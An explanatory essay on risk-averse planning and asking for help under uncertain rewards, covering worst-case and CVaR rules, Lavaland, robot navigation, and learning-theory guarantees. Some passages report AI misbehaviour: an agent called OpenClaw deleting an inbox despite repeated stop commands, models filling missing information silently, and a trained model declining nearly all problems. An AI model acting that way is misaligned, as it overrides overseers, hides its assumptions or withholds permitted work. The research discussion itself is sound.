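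Averaging takes the stakes into account, which is why a robot that is 90% sure the jar is rubbish still leaves it. Standard decision theory would recommend averaging if the posterior and the payoffs were accurate. The argument for extra caution is that they often aren't. For example, nothing in Alice's training grounds suggests that lava is as likely to be wonderful as deadly, and the weight of +10 comes only from the robot's starting assumptions.

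There are three common alternatives:

- The worst case scores an action by its lowest payoff under any hypothesis.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff over the worst few per cent of the posterior.
- A variance penalty subtracts some multiple of the payoff's variance from its average.

If the robot is 97% sure that the jar is rubbish, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | Discard | Leave | Choice |
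|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.37 | 0 | Discard |
| Worst case | −20 | 0 | Leave |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −11.6 | 0 | Leave |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | −0.91 | 0 | Leave |

The worst 5% consists of the 3% in which the jar is treasured and another 2% in which it is rubbish, so the CVaR is

(0.03 × (−20) + 0.02 × 1) / 0.05 = −11.6

Value at risk, the measure that Brown, Cui and Niekum used, misses this rare loss. CVaR includes it, but strong enough evidence can still outweigh it. At 99.8% certainty, the CVaR of discarding the jar rises to +0.16 and the robot discards it. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would keep the jar as long as "treasured" remained a hypothesis.

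Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer mix two of these rules by maximising

λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst few per cent. At 97% certainty, the robot would discard the jar only if λ were above about 0.97. Linear programming can find the best plan, and took a few hundred seconds on a laptop for problems with thousands of states. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies CVaR repeatedly within a plan, for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. Its planners had smaller losses in the worst cases than risk-neutral ones, although their uncertainty was not specifically about what people want.

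A variance penalty counts good surprises against an action. Suppose opening a box is worth 1 with probability 90% and 20 with probability 10%, while leaving it shut is worth 0. Opening it can only help. But the average is 2.9 and the variance is 32.5, so subtracting even a tenth of the variance gives −0.35, and the robot leaves the box shut.

### The worst case along a path

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the worst-case rule, with a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior standing in for all the hypotheses. They tried it in two ways. One finds the path whose total reward is highest under whichever sampled weights suit that path least:

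maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

The other takes the minimum afresh at every state sₜ along the path:

maximise over ξ: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(sₜ)

Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of ice, both new to the robot. One sample of weights gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse. When the whole path is scored at once, the two squares add 0 under either sample. When each step is scored separately, they add −20, because the rule takes the −10 for each square from a different sample.

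The step-by-step rule is more pessimistic, and it can combine fears that no single hypothesis supports. Even so, it was substantially more robust in the researchers' preliminary tests. They suspect that the reason lies in the sampling. Suppose one sample in ten treats any given new terrain as very bad, independently of the others, and the robot draws 100 samples. It will almost certainly draw a bad weight for each of three new terrains. But only one sample in 1,000 condemns all three at once, and the chance of drawing at least one of those is

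1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

The whole-path rule needs such a sample to account for the full danger of a path that crosses all three, while the step-by-step rule can combine the dangers found in separate samples.

### Results in Lavaland

The main experiment measured how often robots entered lava on test maps with 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Some robots followed the written reward literally, while others inferred a posterior over possible rewards and planned for the worst case at each step. When the robots had a built-in feature for lava, the cautious planners avoided lava that the literal ones drove through. The cautious planners were also misled less often by squares where the two sensors disagreed.

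The cautious planner did nearly as well in the harder version, which had 50 noisy readings per square and no feature for lava. The designer's program had fitted a reward to those readings using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The worst-case rule selects the weights, among those still possible, that give lava a very low score.

All the methods entered lava more often in the version where a classifier labels the terrain first. The literal robot had a fair chance of meeting at least one lava square that the classifier had labelled "target". The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer both a reward that explained the training behaviour and its uncertainty about that reward from terrain the classifier had already labelled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates only in bar charts, so the exact increase is hard to state.

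Lavaland also favours caution. The only unfamiliar terrain is deadly, and there is usually a familiar way round it.

### Cautious compared with what?

Adding a constant to every payoff under one hypothesis doesn't change which action that hypothesis prefers. It doesn't change the choice of an agent that maximises the average either, since every action gains equally. But it can reverse the choice of an agent that plans for the worst case. These are the same payoffs for the jar, measured first against leaving it and then against discarding it:

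| | If rubbish | If treasured | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaving counts as 0** | | | |
| Discard | +1 | −20 | −20 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Discarding counts as 0** | | | |
| Discard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave | −1 | +20 | −1 |

The robot leaves the jar in the upper half, but in the lower half it throws the jar away to avoid the risk of losing a point. It chooses whichever action counts as zero unless another action is better under every hypothesis.

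A designer therefore has to choose a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. Measuring against the initial state makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Measuring against the average features of its behaviour in training makes it look for something similar to what it did there. The last option compares each path with all the others by subtracting

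cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ

from its reward under each sample of weights wᵢ. This behaves like a smoothed version of the best reward available under those weights. For the jar, the worst case is then −1.3 for leaving and −20 for discarding, whichever action the designer had set to zero.

Despite that advantage, the training average worked best in Lavaland. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so a path like the old ones usually existed. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In a kitchen, the training average could be dangerous. If the robot perceives the starter only as old food, and it always discarded old food in training, discarding the jar is the familiar choice.

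The choice of reference point also changed the agent's route in a small grid that Brown and colleagues tested. A demonstrator had crossed only white squares, which left the penalty for red ones unclear. When the agent planned for the worst few per cent of possible total rewards, it took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might be bad too and the short cut crossed fewer of them. When the researchers measured reward relative to the demonstrator's path instead, the agent avoided red squares.

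### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to this kind of planning. A robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about avoids good things as well as bad ones, including "a giant pot of gold". If an unfamiliar square is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1,000, its average value is 499.5, but the worst-case rule counts only the −1. The researchers hoped that follow-up questions to the designer would solve this, but an agent can't ask them when the designer is unreachable.

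The worst-case rule's choice also depends on how many hypotheses the agent samples. A hypothesis with a probability of 3% turns up in a sample of ten only 26% of the time, but in a sample of 100 it turns up 95% of the time. The same robot could therefore throw the jar away with a small sample and keep it with a large one. With enough hypotheses, nearly everything new looks dangerous. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that refuses to cross a patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

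Sometimes the worst-case rule can't choose at all. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, consider a program that must pick a good reply from several candidates, where each hypothesis labels every reply as good (1) or bad (0). If one reply is good under every remaining hypothesis, the rule finds it. But suppose there are two replies, and only the first is good under some hypotheses, while only the second is good under others. Each reply then has a worst-case score of 0, so the rule ranks them equally, even though one of them is good.

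### Caution on roads and in written answers

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested cautious planning on a wheeled robot in a simulated village. A person steered the robot almost entirely along asphalt, in an area with no mud. The robot then had to reach goals where the shortest way might cross mud. The baseline method gave mud a weight of 0, simply because it had never seen any, and grass −0.30, so it preferred mud to grass. The new method computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, starting either from a uniform prior or from one that encoded some preference between terrains. The averages over five runs were:

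| | Baseline | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of path in mud, scenario 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| Share of path in mud, scenario 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of path in mud, scenario 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Path length, scenario 1 | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| Path length, scenario 2 | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| Path length, scenario 3 | 465 | 455 | 493 |

In the second scenario, avoiding mud made the journey about 60% longer. In the other two it added little or nothing.

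However, these results don't test the method's worst-case rule, which was meant to give a terrain its lowest possible weight if the uncertainty about it reached 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the robot used the average weight both times. It avoided mud because the allowed weights ran from −2 to +1, with an average of −0.5, so an unknown terrain started with a negative weight. Assumptions like this can make an agent cautious even when it maximises expected reward, or reckless if they make unknown terrain look good.

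A 2023 experiment on simulated 12-by-12 grids combined cautious planning with questions like those of Mindermann and colleagues. While the true reward was unclear, the cautious planner earned less than one that used the average reward, but its routes had rewards that varied less between hypotheses. Once the answers had identified the reward, both planners did equally well. When new features kept appearing, the cautious planner's routes had about half the variance of the other planner's. Subtracting the variance once worked better than subtracting it 100 times or taking the worst of 10 or 100 samples. A program answered the questions using the true reward, so the experiment did not test what happens when an owner is on a flight and can't answer.

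With language models, a system can generate many answers and choose among them without asking anyone. In best-of-N selection, it picks the one of N candidates that a reward model scores highest. As N grows, the candidates are more likely to include a strange answer that the reward model overrates. Yu and colleagues, whose novelty detector uses the reward model's own features, subtract a novelty penalty from the score:

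cautious score = reward − λ × novelty

They tested this on answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. With 512 candidates per question, the share of correct choices was:

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus novelty | Lowest novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

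On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model reached 17.3% at its best value of N before falling to 1.7%. Taking the answer the detector rated most ordinary, without using the reward model, did better than either method that used it, even though the detector had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Correct answers to school mathematics problems usually look ordinary, so the penalty seldom does much harm there. It would do more harm in work where the best answer is unusual.

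### When stopping is the worst choice

A cautious agent sometimes has to act, because doing nothing can be risky. Brown and colleagues tested this in a factory with ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive. Leaving a machine alone is cheap on average, but the chance of very costly damage rises as the machine ages. An agent that optimised for the average outcome never replaced anything. An agent that considered only the worst 1% of outcomes sometimes replaced parts in middle-aged machines and always did so in the oldest ones.

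On a road, inaction can be dangerous or useless. Brown and colleagues mention a car so cautious about unlikely events that it never merges onto a busy highway. The Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions in San Francisco held up an ambulance and fire crews. Worst-case planning would account for such harm only if the designer had included it in the payoffs.

The value a designer gives to stopping determines how often the agent will do it. Under the rewards described in *TIAR* (2026), a language model gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so it should decline when its chance of being right is below 50%. For the jar, discarding becomes worthwhile above 95.2% if leaving it is worth 0. If guests are due and leaving any unidentified jar on the counter would lose 5 points, the threshold falls to

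(20 − 5) / 21 = 71.4%

Training can make an agent decline far more often than it should. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small language model on number problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a high penalty, answering was worthwhile only if the model had more than a 90% chance of being right. Both training runs with this penalty produced a model that declined at least 99% of 500 new problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training. With a penalty one-sixteenth as large, the model declined 1% to 3%.

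Telling a model about the stakes doesn't reliably make it cautious either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence rightly stayed about the same when the penalty for errors rose. But the models kept answering even when that confidence implied they should decline, and their average score on hard tests became negative. A designer who wants a cautious fallback may do better to compute the choice outside the model, from its stated confidence and the payoffs.

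### Choosing a fallback

An agent without an answer usually has more options than acting and stopping. Suppose clearing the rest of the counter is worth 5 points. Moving the jar to a shelf earns 0.8 if it is rubbish, because the counter is clear, and loses 0.5 if it is treasured, because the owner has to look for it. If the robot is 90% sure that the jar is rubbish, the options compare as follows:

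| Fallback | If rubbish | If treasured | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear the rest and leave the jar until someone answers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clear the rest and move the jar to a shelf | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.67 |
| Clear everything, discard the jar and report it | 6 | −15 | 3.9 |

Stopping all work is worse than leaving only the jar, whichever hypothesis is true, but it makes sense when the uncertainty affects the whole task or the agent can't tell which parts are safe. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent that stops name the missing details, ask only for what the next step needs, and state what it will do once it has them. If the agent can't tell whether its last action worked, it should check again a limited number of times without trying new kinds of action.

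Moving the jar to a shelf has the highest average because the owner can undo it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found little gain from asking first in such cases. But the robot has to judge what is reversible using the same limited knowledge that made it unsure about the jar. If the shelf is above a hot oven, the heat may kill the culture in the jar, and a robot that doesn't know the culture is alive won't expect that.

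Of the options in the table, leaving one part of the task until later has the best worst case. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that sends a question and, while it waits, carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search its records for the answer, and if it finds it, it withdraws the question.

In one example, the person is available half the time and the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with one more piece of work should ask at once, because a reply may arrive while it is busy. Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, so an agent that defers well may ask more questions. The model assumes that a correct answer eventually comes. If none does, deferring turns into stopping, and even the decision about the jar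 can't be deferred forever, because the starter will die if nobody feeds it.

Carrying on and reporting suits choices that the user can still change, such as marking the 120 doubtful customer records as possible duplicates. Many models carry on without reporting. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with simulated users. Most GPT and Claude models stated the assumptions they made about missing information, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gaps silently. If a model doesn't state its assumptions, a traveller who relies on public transport might book a hotel before discovering that the plan requires a car.

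Instructions did little to change this habit. Song and colleagues told each of two Gemma models to handle missing information in the way it normally used least. The requested behaviour rose from 1.6% to 11.6% of cases in the larger model and stayed at 1.6% in the smaller one.

A report also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. The owner can't recover her starter if she learns it was thrown away only after the rubbish has been collected. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, gives no credit for a warning that follows a consequential action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes failures that people can see but have no chance to stop, and others in which the agent carries on when they try to stop it. In one case, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

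## Can any asking rule guarantee that disaster is avoided?

A good fallback limits the damage when nobody answers, but it doesn't help if an agent does irreparable harm because it never asked. Most of the asking rules described so far offer no guarantee against this. KnowNo guarantees a success rate, but only on average and only for tasks like those in its calibration set. Learning theorists have proved stronger results, some of which hold even if an adversary picks the situations the agent faces.

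### Knowing what you know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a very strict version of the problem. A learner receives inputs one at a time and must either predict each output accurately or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then sees the correct output. One inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure. The learner has to keep the chance of failure below a set level and stay within a limit on its "I don't know" answers.

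If the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and the answers it gets are reliable, a simple method works. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. It asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about a new input, and otherwise gives the answer they share. Each reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions.

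Suppose the kitchen robot has four hypotheses about which containers its owner keeps:

| Hypothesis | Bubbling, in plastic | Still, in glass | Bubbling, in glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she keeps nothing | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| B: she keeps what bubbles | Keep | Discard | Keep |
| C: she keeps what is in glass | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| D: she keeps both kinds | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The robot finds a plastic tub of something bubbling. The hypotheses conflict, so it asks, and the owner says "keep", which eliminates A and C. Next it finds a glass jar of something that isn't bubbling. B and D conflict, so it asks again, and the owner says "discard", which eliminates D. When the robot reaches the sourdough starter, bubbling in its glass jar, only B is left, so it keeps the starter without asking. It has used two of its three possible questions.

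The limit on the number of questions depends on the number of hypotheses, which can be far smaller than the number of situations. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular starts them, and another prevents them whenever he is present. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so 89 questions are always enough.

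Inconsistent answers need more questions. If a person says "keep" to the same question only some of the time, estimating that frequency to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes up to

ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 185 questions

Some kinds of rule also take very many questions to learn without mistakes. One kind requires several features at once, such as "keep it if it is in glass, labelled and bubbling". With 40 possible features, a learner that is allowed to guess will make at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong can need on the order of a million questions.

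The method also assumes that the true rule is on the list. The owner's actual rule may be to keep whatever she feeds, which fits both of her answers. An unfed starter stops bubbling, so if the robot had found the starter in that state, it would have followed hypothesis B and thrown it away without asking. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt their framework to cases where the true rule is not among the hypotheses.

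### Small risks over many steps

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow an agent some mistakes but try to limit the total harm. By "catastrophe" they mean any irreparable harm, so the loss of a starter counts as well as a car crash. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe, assuming that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

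μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μₜ is the payoff at step t. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns from the mentor alone.

A small risk at each step can add up to a large one. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of disaster at every step has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 steps without one. A mentor whose risk is 1 in 100,000 per step has about a 99% chance. The agent's regret is the difference, about 0.62.

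In most learning theory, the goal is only for average regret per step to approach zero, which is too weak to rule out disaster. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T steps, and each mistake has a 5% chance of being disastrous. In 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes and has a 0.6% chance of avoiding disaster. In a million steps its error rate is ten times lower, but it makes 1,000 mistakes and is almost certain to cause a disaster. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also require that the agent ask its mentor for help on a share of steps that approaches zero, because an agent that always asked would be as safe as the mentor but would never work alone.

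### Borrowing an answer from a similar case

To ask less often, the agent must reuse old answers in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the situations are similar, a property they call local generalization. In symbols,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the present situation, x′ is an earlier one, π(x) is what the mentor would do in x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations when each is written as a list of numbers, and L is a constant. The left side compares what the mentor would do now with what the mentor did in the earlier case, if each action were taken in the present situation. If L is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying the earlier action adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk.

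The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

### Why asking less and less can be fatal

Local generalization alone does not guarantee that an agent avoids disaster. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

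The proof uses a world with no pattern for the agent to learn. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, a slope gentle enough to satisfy local generalization. Because both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the next.

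Take a million steps, 100 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1. The agent can ask in at most 1% of the sections, so it has to guess in the rest, and it is wrong on about 495,000 steps. The wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of survival is about

e^(−495,000 / 40,000) = e^(−12.4)

or 4 in a million. The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million sections, wrong actions would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive about 78% of the time.

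### When the mentor's behaviour has a pattern

The answer changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers matches some policy in the class. The rules "discard anything more sour than c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule discards the milder of two jars and keeps the sourer one. In the coin-toss world, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows with T.

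For a class with a finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both approach zero. It also requires some randomness in the situations, so that an adversary can't aim at exact weak spots. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes that requirement, but even the sourness rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that approximates the whole class, and at each step it does the following:

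1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If even that situation is too far away, it asks, follows the answer and stores it. If not, it takes the proposed action.

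The third step is stricter than an ordinary novelty detector. A kitchen robot that proposes to discard a jar has to find a similar case in which the owner discarded something, so a similar jar that she kept doesn't count.

The proof bounds the added risk by multiplying the number of mistakes by the most risk that one mistake can add. The random questions limit the number of mistakes by steadily shifting weight to policies that act like the mentor. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake, which by local generalization is at most L times the permitted distance. The check can't trigger questions forever, because the stored answers gradually cover the space of situations.

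When one number describes the situation, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/3), while the permitted distance shrinks as T^(−2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes 100 mistakes in a million steps, each adding at most 0.0001, for a total of at most 0.01. In a billion steps it makes 1,000 mistakes, each adding at most 0.000001, for a total of at most 0.001. The longer run is therefore safer overall, despite having more mistakes. The agent has to know T to choose the distance, though standard techniques can remove that requirement.

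### Actions that can't be undone

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in worlds where an action can permanently close off options. It gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns by trial and error can't find out which is which until it is too late.

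Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. Many earlier guarantees instead compared the agent with the best behaviour available from whatever situation it had reached. By that standard, an agent that takes the bad action does perfectly well, because nothing it does afterwards can change the outcome.

The algorithm again follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. It earns high reward because the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function can count ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would as the catastrophe. An agent that is safe by every such standard must pass through nearly the same situations as the mentor, and so earns nearly the same reward. Over T steps, its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret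 in the safety problem. If the safety regret over a million steps is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 10,000 points out of a possible million. The loss per step approaches zero as T grows, although the total can keep rising.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020) had earlier reached a related guarantee without a measure of distance in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent keeps a posterior over models of how the world works and what it rewards. It adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until they cover a fixed share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

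The agent's pessimism gives it little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its posterior, then uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If that value exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent learns to choose the 1 more often.

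One safety theorem shows that, for any event in a broad class that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses an imaginary trap. For any event E, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can count against the trap model without counting equally against the true one, so the trap model keeps its share of the posterior relative to the truth. If β is high enough to include it, every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The chance that this protection fails is at most

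(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent first gave to the true model, and c is the probability of the trap model relative to the true one. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance below 1% requires β to be 99.9999%.

The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by allowing an enormous class of programs, but nobody can compute the posterior over that class in practice. The theorem's protection for the starter also depends on what the robot observes. If the robot's sensors record the same thing for live starter and old batter, throwing out the starter does not count as a new event, and the protection does not cover it.

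*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to an agent that only imitates. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the person assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the owner would discard a jar and a 30% chance that she would keep it, while another gives 20% and 80%. The agent discards the jar with probability 20%, keeps it with probability 30%, and asks with probability 50%.

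One experiment tested this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent and asked for help on an average of 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem explains little of this success. With these settings, it limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking to about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally likely, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway because each probability is at most 1.

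Asking matters even for an agent that only has to stay close to an imitation of a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that in new situations an ordinary Bayesian imitator must allow for many possibilities, including actions the person would never take. Under a common training penalty, an agent that always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability p is penalized by the natural logarithm of 1/p. The penalty should be infinite for an action the person would never take, but if the imitator gives that action a probability of 1%, the penalty is only 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh. An imitator that asked when unsure would avoid this problem in theory, but the version with proven guarantees requires too much computation to run.

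### What the theorems need from the world

The theorems describe what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, and a real agent may never get near that limit. In the 2025 result, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. Leaving out constants, that gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
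|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A kitchen robot's camera produces far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

The algorithm also needs as input a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Nobody can write down that class for a household, and an owner who changes her mind doesn't have the fixed policy that the proofs assume. If her policy lies outside the class, the distance check still limits the harm from each mistake, but the number of mistakes may keep growing. In the one-number example, an agent that was wrong on 5% of a million steps would make 50,000 mistakes. If each added the full 0.0001 to the risk, the agent's chance of survival would be less than 1%.

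The mentor in these models always answers immediately, unlike an owner on a flight or Waymo's staff during the San Francisco blackout. The proofs also measure regret relative to the mentor, so the mentor's own errors don't count. The remote agent in Austin wrongly told a car that the school bus had no active signals. Acting on that answer would have added no regret by this measure. Plaut and colleagues accept that their guarantee is of little use without a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that people should perhaps not use AI where no such mentor exists.

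The similarity measure is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose the robot's description of a container covers colour, smell and texture but not whether the contents are alive. A jar of starter and a jar of spoiled batter could then be 0.01 apart, although discarding the batter is harmless and discarding the starter is certain to be irreparable. Local generalization would hold only if L were at least 100, which makes the guarantee very weak. If the two descriptions were identical, local generalization couldn't hold for any L, and the robot would discard the starter without asking.

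Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would make them look misleadingly similar. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. They acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. A trained network can fall short of this. The CoinRun agent's features, for example, apparently left out the coin. The theorems therefore show that asking is enough for an agent that can recognise unfamiliar situations, but they don't show how to build one.

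*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. It gives a rule for when language-model agents should act or defer, with a limit on how often they act wrongly. The guarantee depends on the untested assumption that the agents' description of the situation is adequate, and the chance that an assumption fails is added to the limit. If the rule allows 5% wrong actions and there is a 10% chance that the description omits something important, the limit becomes 15%.

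That paper recommends keeping the description short, because the margin for uncertainty shrinks more slowly with added examples when the description is longer. By its formula, halving the margin takes 16 times as many examples if the description consists of two numbers, and 4,096 times as many if it consists of ten. But a shorter description is more likely to leave out something that matters.
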